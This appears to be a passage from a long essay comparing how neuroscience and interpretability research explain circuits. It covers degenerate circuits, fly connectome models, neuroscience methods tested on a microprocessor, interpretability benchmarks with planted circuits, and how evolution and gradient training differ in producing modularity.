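Different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, which is called degeneracy. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many settings must lead to the same output. Circuits with the same output may still respond differently when an experimenter disturbs them. In a later set of simulated circuits, from *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven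 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the permitted range, even though the circuits had closely matched rhythms.

Degeneracy fits the comparison to kludges, whose solutions we would expect to be idiosyncratic, but it makes measurements harder to use. Prinz and colleagues point out that neuroscientists usually average over animals, assuming the differences are noise. If every animal has its own working combination, the average may not describe any of them.

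The account of a pacemaker, inhibition and recovery still applies to the whole family of circuits, and it can explain some of the failures. In certain circuits, the PY neuron fired before the LP neuron because PY received mostly fast inhibition and LP mostly slow, so PY recovered first. But in many other circuits, the settings didn't obviously explain the behaviour. Researchers understand how the rhythm arises in general better than they understand how any particular set of settings produces it.

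### What complete fly wiring diagrams predict

Since 2024, researchers have had a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the whole brain of an adult fly, and newer ones include the nerve cord, which controls the legs. The diagrams show which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strong a synapse is, how easily a neuron fires, or how quickly connections change with learning. Anyone who builds a working model has to supply that missing information.

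One approach is to run a simulation with simple standard values. Shiu and colleagues did this for the brain in 2024, and experiments confirmed most of their predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used Shiu's settings unchanged to model the brain and nerve cord together, with 172,433 neurons.

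They first tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly was already known, after writing down what would count as success. Seven passed, including one that makes a fly extend its mouthparts in response to sugar and one that triggers escape from a looming object. They also required each effect to disappear when they shuffled the connections. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of the target neuron's input.

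Some failures had identifiable causes. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump could not drive its muscle neuron, because in the fly the two have an electrical connection that the diagram omits. When the researchers added one by hand, the pathway worked. Other pathways worked only when the rest of the network was already active. The model also wrongly treated a neuron called APL as exciting its targets, when in the fly it inhibits them. An odour activated 68% of the cells in one memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in the animal, mainly because a loop of cells earlier in the smell pathway kept one another active. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers cut one class of synapse in that loop to 15% of its original strength.

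Minnick and colleagues then gave the network a simulated body. It reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, while a network with shuffled connections reached 18%. This is good evidence that the real wiring matters, but weaker evidence that the model walks as a fly does, because the researchers wrote the rule that converted nerve activity into steps and turns. Two of the seven successful pathways were for steering, and the extra leg activity they produced would turn the simulated body the wrong way.

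Another approach is to find the missing values by training. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model with fixed wiring between 64 types of visual cell and trained its 734 other parameters to estimate motion in film clips. Although the training used no recordings from neurons, many of the model's cells, including T4 and T5, came to respond much as the real cells do in flies.

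In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested all 50 released versions of the trained model. Real flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients, an illusion that depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 versions would show it. Only three did for each of the pattern's two orientations, and none did for both. The versions also differed internally. With T4 and T5 silenced, 40 of them could handle at most two of eight test clips, while the other ten handled more. A researcher who studied only one version could therefore reach a conclusion about the circuit that did not hold for the rest.

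The choice of settings can reverse a conclusion about the wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared real and shuffled connections in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours. The real wiring was 0.09 more accurate than the shuffled version when the settings were tuned to make the real wiring work, and also when each version had its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with measurements from flies, the real wiring was 0.09 less accurate. With the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Since flies do learn, something in the model must be wrong. For the compass ring, the real arrangement was necessary for a lasting bump under every method of comparison.

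Even for the compass, the ring theory does not explain how the neurons stay in tune. Yad and Nabila trained models on the compass wiring of four flies. The models held a heading to within about 1.6°, but changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. A model trained on one fly's wiring did little better than chance on another's. Wiring diagrams made from images of the same fly with different synapse-detection methods differed nearly as much as those of the two most similar flies. In a living fly, the compass loses accuracy gradually in the dark, so its neurons must have some way of staying in tune that the models lack.

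### What the successes have in common

Researchers can write the tasks of the compass and the motion detector as equations. The worm's whole nervous system has the task of keeping the worm alive, which doesn't suggest a particular mechanism to look for. Some of the difference between success and failure therefore comes from how much of the nervous system researchers tried to explain. Nobody has explained the fly's whole nervous system either, and parts of the worm's are well understood.

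Many different circuits can perform the same well-defined task. In the simulation, hundreds of thousands of circuits produce the stomach rhythm as specified by 15 measurements. The compass task is more restrictive because the circuit must hold every heading equally well and move smoothly between headings, which rules out most arrangements of a small ring.

The physical layout of neurons has also helped researchers. The ellipsoid body is a ring, so Seelig and Jayaraman could watch the activity representing the fly's heading move around it. Fly vision uses repeated columns that each receive input from one part of the scene, so researchers can tell which points a cell compares. If the compass neurons had been scattered at random through the brain, the computation could have been the same but much harder to notice.

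Chemical signals outside the wiring distinguish the cases less clearly. They are part of why the worm is hard to predict, and the stomach circuit produces different rhythms under different chemicals. But they also affect the fly's compass. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues, 2025) shows that octopamine, a chemical messenger, directs how the fly learns to link landmarks to headings. Even so, the mechanism that holds and shifts the bump could be explained without octopamine.

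Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the two successes share nearly all of them. A failure may also be due to the method used. This is hard to rule out because a nervous system has no known correct explanation to check the results against, unlike the microprocessor on which other researchers have tried neuroscience's methods.

### Whether hard tasks make mechanisms intelligible

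In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) give a general reason why the task should matter so much. They accept that a network may have no short formula that people can follow, but argue that it can still be intelligible if people understand why it had to turn out as it did. Biologists explain fins this way, by pointing to what swimming requires.

Their argument rests on what they call the contravariance principle. Call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The systems that solve A are then a subset of those that solve B:

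solutions(A) ⊆ solutions(B).

Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. In support of this idea, the internal activity of networks trained only to label photographs predicts the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain better than earlier models built for that purpose. Cao and Yamins conclude that scientists should study demanding, realistic tasks, because simplified tasks have many irrelevant solutions. Keeping the network small also reduces the number of possible solutions, and they mention the fly's compass as an example.

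Different species seem to have evolved the same algorithm for tracking direction, with different wiring. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) found that the locust's compass can work as a ring attractor, like the fly's, although its wiring differs. According to *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, young zebrafish also appear to have a ring attractor.

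The argument's weak step is inferring that fewer solutions will be similar solutions, since a small subset can still be scattered. When Prinz and colleagues tightened their standard, they eliminated eight out of nine circuits that fired in the right order, and the rest still covered almost the full range of settings. Cao and Yamins could reply that real circuits must also work under many chemical conditions, which the simulation did not test. They could also reply that the remaining circuits are alike in the ways that matter, since all of them use a pacemaker and recovery from inhibition. But then the principle predicts a shared outline and few of the details. Dhawan's 50 models had the same wiring and training task but relied on T4 and T5 to different degrees. Cao and Yamins themselves allow that some features of a brain may be accidents of history that the task does not explain.

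Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) are more pessimistic about finding simple rules. In *Direct-fit to nature*, they argue that brains and artificial networks both adjust enormous numbers of connections to fit enormous amounts of experience, and handle new cases by interpolating between examples they have already met. If the examples are dense enough, this works about as well as knowing the underlying rule.

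Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed between 5 and 15, because it had never learned that the wave repeats. They then trained the same network on an arbitrary wiggly curve over the wider range, and it fitted that just as well, although the curve followed no rule. An experimenter who tested the first network with sine waves might report that it represents a sine function. Hasson and colleagues think this would be misleading, since the pattern came from the data. They suspect that many tidy findings in neuroscience likewise reflect the design of the experiment.

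The sine wave example shows that a network can perform well without having the general rule, but it doesn't show that nobody could work out what the network does instead. The compass is a clear exception to the strongest form of Hasson and colleagues' view, because a short equation describes how it stores a heading, and researchers found cells that do what the equation requires. Their main examples are faces and language, which vary in far more ways than a heading does. Much of the skill in handling them may consist of details that no short rule contains, as Lillicrap and Kording argued of object recognition.

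Cao and Yamins also rely on networks that recognise images, so the two accounts disagree more about what would count as explaining the systems than about the systems themselves. The demands of a task may explain why a network and a monkey's brain developed similar features, even if neither can be reduced to rules. But that explanation gives little help with the test that Sharkey and colleagues set, which is to predict what a particular network will do with an unfamiliar input. Predicting this requires knowing what that network learned, including anything its task did not require.

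## Testing the methods on machines whose workings are known

Researchers can check a method with a known-answer test, which means trying it on a machine that people already understand. Bayes' rule shows how much the method's failure on another system is then worth as evidence of opacity:

odds of opacity after a failure = odds before it × P(failure if opaque) / P(failure if not opaque).

Suppose a method always fails on opaque systems. A failure then multiplies the odds that a system is opaque by only about 1.1 if the method also fails on nine in ten systems that have a plain explanation, but by 20 if it fails on just one in twenty of them. Tests on machines whose workings are known help to estimate how often the method fails on systems that have a plain explanation. Even a reliable method's failure would leave open whether the system was a kludge, an obfuscated program or something else.

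### Neuroscience methods on a games chip

The idea began as a thought experiment. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists studying a radio as they study cells. They would obtain many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged component went with which fault. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a similar story about a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that those with faulty video all have damage to the video card, and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but this doesn't explain how the card draws a picture.

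In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) actually ran the experiment on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon, and traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

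They knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

For the lesion study, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the game's first frame. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The rest made no difference. (The paper puts these at 1,565, one more than the total allows.)

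None of the 186 transistors is specialised for a game, even those that might be called "Donkey Kong transistors". They belong to general parts, such as adders, that any program can use, and the games use those parts differently while starting up. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a one from the fourth binary digit of a sum to the fifth. If Donkey Kong relies on that carry before its first frame and the other two games don't, damaging the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game that needs the same carry would make the transistor look less specialised, even though the transistor hadn't changed. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

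The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

- **Tuning curves.** Neuroscientists measure how a neuron's firing varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. They found transistors with strong tuning, but knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness.
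- **Correlations.** In a sample of 64 transistors, pairs were only weakly correlated, which suggests independence. Yet the numbers switching together were nothing like what independent transistors would produce. Real neurons show the same combination.
- **Regional averages.** Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
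- **Wiring analysis.** An algorithm sorted transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type stored digital states, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared line. Physically, the chip has only one type of transistor.

Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past than from its own past alone. They made the task easier by choosing regions whose functions they already knew. The analysis correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, another storage location. But for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

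Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all the transistors. This approximates a large table of recordings, X, as a product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH.

H holds six patterns of activity over time, and W gives how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Jonas and Kording compared the six patterns with 25 signals inside the chip. Two patterns matched phases of the clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. An experimenter who didn't already know those signals couldn't have labelled the patterns this way.

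The methods therefore recovered some true facts about the chip, but nothing like the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. An engineer who already knew about that cycle could fit the facts into it, but working out the cycle from the facts would be much harder.

### What critics made of the chip study

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the audience was split when Jonas presented the work at a workshop. Some people had thought of doing the same experiment years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man.

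The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can compensate for damage, and change their connections as they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but reply that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, since it is small and deterministic and they could manipulate any part of it.

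Sejnowski's objection applies less strongly to trained networks. Once training ends, a network's weights stay fixed, and researchers have the same complete access to it that Jonas and Kording had to the microprocessor. But a network may still have spare circuits, and nobody designed it in modules.

Other critics thought that better methods would have produced better results. Michael Lewicki, quoted in Communications of the ACM, said that one group's failure does not show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools. Jonas joked about this kind of reply in a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017). He said critics would agree with him about methods A, B and D but find him unfair to method C, which was the one they used.

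Later work partly supports the critics. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with combinations of lesions in a small network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary search had chosen the network's wiring. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical human.

Disabling neuron 0 had little effect on the score. Yet cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, even though disabling the neuron cuts that connection too. To deal with such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

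value of i = average of [score(S with i) − score(S)].

Here S is the set of neurons already working when neuron i is added, and the average runs over many random orders of adding neurons. This method ranked neuron 0 first and traced its importance to its connection with itself. Single lesions can therefore mislead even when an experimenter tries every one. But Shapley values only rank parts by importance, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the important connections separately to learn that these connections let neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

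Kording also returned to the 6502 with Wang in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022). They disturbed transistors one at a time, recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle, and taught a network to recognise such causal pairs from ordinary recordings. They trained it on half of the transistors, with the chip running Donkey Kong, and tested it on the other half. The network averaged 0.48 on a measure of how well a method finds the rare true pairs without many false ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation and Granger causality both averaged 0.13. The network did about as well on the other two games, which were not used in training.

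This is a large improvement, but it required many examples with known answers from the same chip. Nobody has a comparable set for a brain, although researchers could generate one for an artificial network. The answers also changed over time. Disturbing transistor 452 affected many others at one moment and only a few at another. Even with a perfect list of such effects, someone would still have to use it to find the adder.

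A third group of replies concerns how experimenters choose what to test. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests setting the inputs of a single transistor and watching its output, then doing the same with a handful of transistors to discover logic gates, and then with a circuit the size of an adder. The experimenter could then use the wiring diagram to assemble these modules into an account of the whole chip. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

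This is probably the best reply, because it matches how researchers explained the fly's compass and motion detector. In both cases they had a precise hypothesis before they had the wiring. But the reply assumes that there are modules to find, and Benster points out that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised as a hierarchy the way a processor can.

### Networks with planted circuits

Interpretability researchers, like neuroscientists, don't know the true circuits in the systems they want to understand. They often test a proposed circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and seeing whether the network can still do the task. But a faithful circuit might not be the one the network normally uses.

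To know the correct explanation in advance, researchers can build the network themselves. A tool called Tracr compiles a program written in a small language, RASP, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program is then the correct explanation of the network. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these networks look nothing like trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

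Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each part of the circuit to a part of the network and trained the network to respond as the circuit does when an internal value is swapped. Suppose a circuit finds the length of a word and uses it in a later step. The researchers could run it on "cat" but replace the length with the one it found for "horse". The circuit would then behave as if "cat" had five letters, and the network should do the same when they make the corresponding swap in the part assigned to finding the length.

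In an earlier version of this training, parts of the network outside the planned circuit could still influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also swapping values in those parts and penalising any change in the output. They continued training until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data. InterpBench now has 86 such models, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in a language model.

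They then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC replaces the signals passing through connections and removes the connections where this doesn't matter, much as Thompson's program clamped cells on his chip. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates these effects from gradients. A variant, EAP-ig, averages gradients at several points to get a better estimate. The other two methods, both forms of subnetwork probing, learn which parts or connections to switch off.

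ACDC and EAP-ig did best, with no statistically clear difference between them, while plain EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat the form of probing that switches off whole parts. Those two methods had seemed about equally good in an earlier comparison, but it used circuits found by people as the answer key, which was less reliable.

The methods mostly err by missing true connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests EAP, EAP-ig and a new method on 16 InterpBench cases, and missed connections made up between 72% and 81% of each method's errors. EAP-ig missed an average of 1.65 connections per case and added 0.54 false ones. The paper describes false connections as the more serious error in practice, but missed connections matter more to someone trying to establish that a network does nothing beyond what the method found.

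### When a faithful circuit is the wrong one

Results on an ordinary language model are harder to interpret. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares methods on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using a task that researchers had already analysed by hand. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". In the published account, some attention heads, which move information between words, detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

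EAP, EAP-ig and a third method of the same family all found circuits that fully restored the behaviour in a test of swapped values, but they recovered only 60% to 67% of the heads in the published circuit. The third method's circuit overlapped most with the published one, but it did much worse than the other two when the researchers disabled everything outside each circuit, scoring 0.22 against 0.88 for EAP. Scores meant to measure how good an explanation is can therefore rank circuits differently.

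Part of the trouble is that the published circuit used as the answer key was found by experiment and may be incomplete. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), earlier work found inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model. Several circuits might also produce the same answers, just as many different settings produce the lobster's stomach rhythm.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test:

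| Method | Planted circuits (Gupta and colleagues) | Share of published heads found in GPT-2 Small (*CircuitKIT*) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Among the best | 13% |
| EAP-ig | Among the best | 60% |
| EAP | Poor | 60% |

The two tests used different settings, and one scored connections while the other scored heads, so their results in the table are not directly comparable. The table does show that doing well on planted circuits does not guarantee doing well on a trained model. Doing badly on planted circuits may not predict doing badly on a trained model either. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until they performed perfectly. This could have hurt EAP's results in a way that ordinary models would not.

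Testing on machines whose workings are known can also help researchers find better measurements than faithfulness. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called susceptibilities on simple machines whose rules can be read in full. The experiments used 38,019 finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few internal states. On a set of test strings, all of them accepted exactly the strings that contained an A or a 0. But some sent accepted and rejected strings through separate intermediate states, while others used the same states for both.

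To measure a susceptibility, the researchers allow the machine's rules to contain small errors and shift the mix of inputs slightly towards one string, x. They then see how a measure of error for one rule, φ, responds:

χ = (1/β) · ∂E[φ]/∂ε, at ε = 0.

Here ε is the size of the shift, E averages over slightly altered versions of the machine, and β sets how strongly that average favours versions that still work. Snikkers and colleagues proved that if a machine has separate paths, certain blocks in the table of these values have rank at most 2, meaning that every row in the block is a combination of the same two rows. Among the automata they tested, this pattern appeared only in machines with separate paths.

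The method could therefore distinguish machines that gave identical test answers but were organised differently inside. But the automata had only five states, and the theorem concerns a kind of structure that the researchers had defined in advance.

### How far the tests resemble trained networks

InterpBench models are closer to ordinary networks than Tracr's are. The spread of their weights is similar to that of ordinary networks, and ACDC behaves on them more as it does on networks trained in the usual way. But they are very small, and each performs one task with few features. Gupta and colleagues decided they could not use the models to assess sparse autoencoders, a popular method for extracting features from superposition, because there would be too little to extract.

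In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) tested how well sparse autoencoders and other methods could locate variables that matter for a task in language models. The autoencoders' features did no better than plain neurons. The best method was supervised, meaning that researchers train it to find a particular variable, so it helped to know what to look for, as it did on the 6502. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants later improved results on the same benchmark by combining circuit-finding methods and by using nonlinear methods to locate variables. However, the benchmark's circuit scores measure faithfulness, so they cannot settle whether a method found the right circuit.

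Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is useful as a minimum standard, because a method that cannot find accurate circuits in such simple models will not give faithful results in the largest ones. This argument is reasonable when a method fails because it cannot handle the computation, but it is less convincing for EAP, whose poor result may come from the unusual gradients.

The planted circuits also have fairly clean boundaries, because the training penalised any influence from outside them. When the researchers replaced a part's activity with its average, only parts inside the circuit had any effect, but when they set the activity to zero, parts outside it had an effect too. This could mean that the planted circuits are not quite the true ones, or that setting activity to zero is an unreliable test, as many researchers believe.

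A newer approach confines a behaviour to a known part of a real language model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a method that adds trainable units to a model and trains only some of them on examples of one chosen behaviour. Researchers know that any circuit for the behaviour must lie among those units, and they check this by ablation. They don't know which of those units the circuit uses, and some may suppress the behaviour. This approach makes the test more realistic, but researchers still choose where the behaviour can go, whereas ordinary training can spread it through the whole network.

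## Whether evolution and gradient descent produce separable parts

Evolution is a search that rewards only performance, yet it produces organisms that are less tangled than the word "kludge" suggests. This counts against the assumption, usual among people who call trained networks kludges, that any such search will leave a tangle. Experiments with simulated evolution have identified several conditions that lead to modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact little. Ordinary gradient training lacks some of these conditions.

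### Tinkering with repeated patterns

Jacob argued in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) that natural selection works more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer starts with a plan and uses materials and tools made for the job, while a tinkerer makes something workable out of odds and ends. One of his examples was the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured fish with pouches there, and the pouches eventually became lungs.

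Tinkerers who face the same problem tend to reach different solutions. The eyes of octopuses and humans work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in humans. Old parts can also take on unexpected roles. Blood clotting, inflammation and one of the immune defences each use a chain of about ten proteins, in which one protein activates the next by cutting it. Fragments from one chain can take part in another. Jacob thought biologists generally couldn't guess such links and had to discover each one in the laboratory.

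Reuse can also make organisms easier to study. Jacob noted that vertebrates have at most 200 types of cell and differ mainly in the number of each type and how the cells are arranged. New genes usually begin as altered copies of old ones, so understanding one protein often helps a biologist understand related proteins.

In *Biological Networks: The Tinkerer as an Engineer* (2003), the systems biologist Uri Alon replied to the tinkering picture by pointing out that biochemical circuits follow principles of good engineering even though they evolved by random tinkering. For example, they reuse a few simple patterns of connections, which Big Biology's *The network motifs that run the world* describes as occurring at every level from genes to whole organisms. In one common pattern, the feedforward loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and both act on gene Z. If Z needs X and Y together, a brief burst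 of X will not switch it on, because Y has had no time to build up. The loop therefore filters out short signals, and a biologist who finds another one can make a good guess about what it does.

These patterns don't make a whole network easy to understand. A loop's behaviour depends on the strengths of its connections, and in the simulated lobster circuits those strengths varied enormously without changing the rhythm. A network could also contain many simple loops with dense connections between them. Researchers have also evolved networks to test whether larger parts can be studied separately.

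### Goals that change and connections that cost something

Biologists can fuse part of one protein to another without losing its function, and they can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts such cases with the messy designs that genetic algorithms usually produce. Organisms and these designs both come from variation and selection, so something else must explain the difference.

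Nadav Kashtan and Alon (2005) suggested that the goals of natural evolution keep changing. They evolved small logic circuits to compute

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Every 20 generations they switched between this goal and a second one, with OR in place of AND. Both goals need the same two intermediate results and differ only in how to combine them. A circuit with a separate part for each XOR can adapt by changing how the parts connect, while a tangled circuit may need many changes.

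When the goal kept switching, the circuits evolved a module for each subgoal and adapted quickly after each switch. With a constant goal, evolution usually produced networks without modules. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, even a network that started out modular soon gained connections that improved its performance but made its modules less separate.

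It is less clear how much of nature's modularity this explains. *Environmental variability* compared bacteria's metabolic networks and found more modularity in species from more variable habitats, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned that link. Nobody knows how often natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they change fast enough to produce modularity.

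Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a cause of modularity that works even when the goal stays the same, namely pressure to limit wiring. Biological connections take resources to build and run, and nervous systems seem to keep their total wiring short. Clune and colleagues evolved networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both sides contained one. Its score was the percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible inputs.

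They ran 50 trials that rewarded performance alone and 50 that also penalised the summed squared length of the connections. The penalty was weak, affecting selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, they measured modularity as

Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected by chance,

using the division into modules that gave the highest Q. In a separate test, they took networks that already performed perfectly and changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse.

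| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The penalty therefore made networks more modular, slightly more accurate and much faster to adapt. To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and the penalty it incurred. Perfect networks existed throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would not favour modular ones. Among the least penalised perfect networks, however, lower penalties went with higher modularity.

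The result also held when the penalty counted connections but ignored their length, and when the researchers shuffled the input positions. It held even for a task with no natural parts (reporting whether any four pixels were on), although modularity was lower. A cluster in a network therefore doesn't necessarily match a part of the task.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports later simulations in which a connection cost also produced hierarchy, with modules inside larger modules. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

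Modularity may also evolve for other reasons. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that it can evolve because one genome must produce different patterns of gene activity in different conditions, such as different parts of the body. Separate modules let evolution add a new pattern without disrupting the old ones, so the goals need not fluctuate. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares two ways that mutations can change the strength of an interaction. If they multiply it by a random number, weak interactions change little and tend to stay weak, which leaves many close to zero. If they add a random number, weak interactions change as fast as strong ones. When the task itself had separate parts, only the multiplying mutations produced modules.

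Clune and colleagues got the most modular networks by combining a penalty on connections with changing goals. Thompson's search had neither, so we would expect a tangled circuit on either account. Ordinary gradient training also usually has a fixed objective and no penalty on connections. Many developers penalise large weights, but this mostly shrinks connections without removing them. Training a network to set most of its weights to zero is closer to a connection penalty.

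### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiments above compare one kind of evolution with another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved network with one trained by gradient descent to do exactly the same thing.

The networks were of an unusual kind that makes every neuron visible. Each one draws a single picture. It takes the position of a pixel and returns the pixel's colour:

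(x, y, d) → (hue, saturation, brightness),

where d is the distance from the centre. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image. The same run also gives the output of each internal neuron at every pixel, so a researcher can draw that neuron as an image too. This shows how the neuron responds to every input on the grid. Nobody could draw such a complete picture for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

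The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program altered or combined the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Users could also continue from images that others had published. The networks started small, and mutations occasionally added neurons and connections. One line of images produced a skull after 74 generations, with earlier images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

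Kumar and colleagues first tried to retrain the skull network from random weights with gradient descent, but all three attempts got stuck. They then rewrote it as an equivalent network with fully connected layers, using extra neurons to pass values along unchanged. When they trained a network with this layout from new random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, the resulting picture looked identical.

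In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then did weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In an evolved network that drew an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly produced distortions with no obvious meaning. The researchers printed sweeps chosen to show each network at its best, but also released the full set.

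They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is *fractured* if the network stores one idea as several disconnected pieces, as when it computes the two sides of a symmetrical skull separately. It is *entangled* if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both problems, including in large models.

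If a network is fractured, someone who explains how it adds numbers in one context may have learned little about how it adds them in another. Ablating one copy of a mechanism might also have no visible effect, because other copies remain. If a network is entangled, ablation can disturb unrelated abilities and so mislead researchers, as Saphra described.

### How far the skull supports the hypothesis

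Because the trained network might represent symmetry along directions that combine neurons rather than in single neurons, Kumar and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The trained network then looked only slightly more organised. When they varied groups of weights in random directions, the evolved skull again changed in orderly ways, while the trained one lost its structure.

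The random sweeps show that the trained network doesn't build its picture on symmetry from the start. When early neurons produce a symmetrical pattern, anything computed from that pattern alone is symmetrical too. The sweeps are weaker evidence that the network has no readable features, because almost any random direction will mix features, even if a well-chosen direction would separate them.

Picbreeder networks use unusual neurons, with functions such as sine waves and bell curves that make repetition and symmetry easy to express. These neurons are a less likely explanation, because the same kind of disorder appeared when Kumar and colleagues trained networks made only of ordinary ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative.

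A bigger difficulty is that the two searches differed in much more than the use of gradients, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Training had a fixed target, while Picbreeder was open-ended, so its users had no shared target and followed whatever looked interesting. Picbreeder's networks also started small and grew, whereas the trained network was full size from the start.

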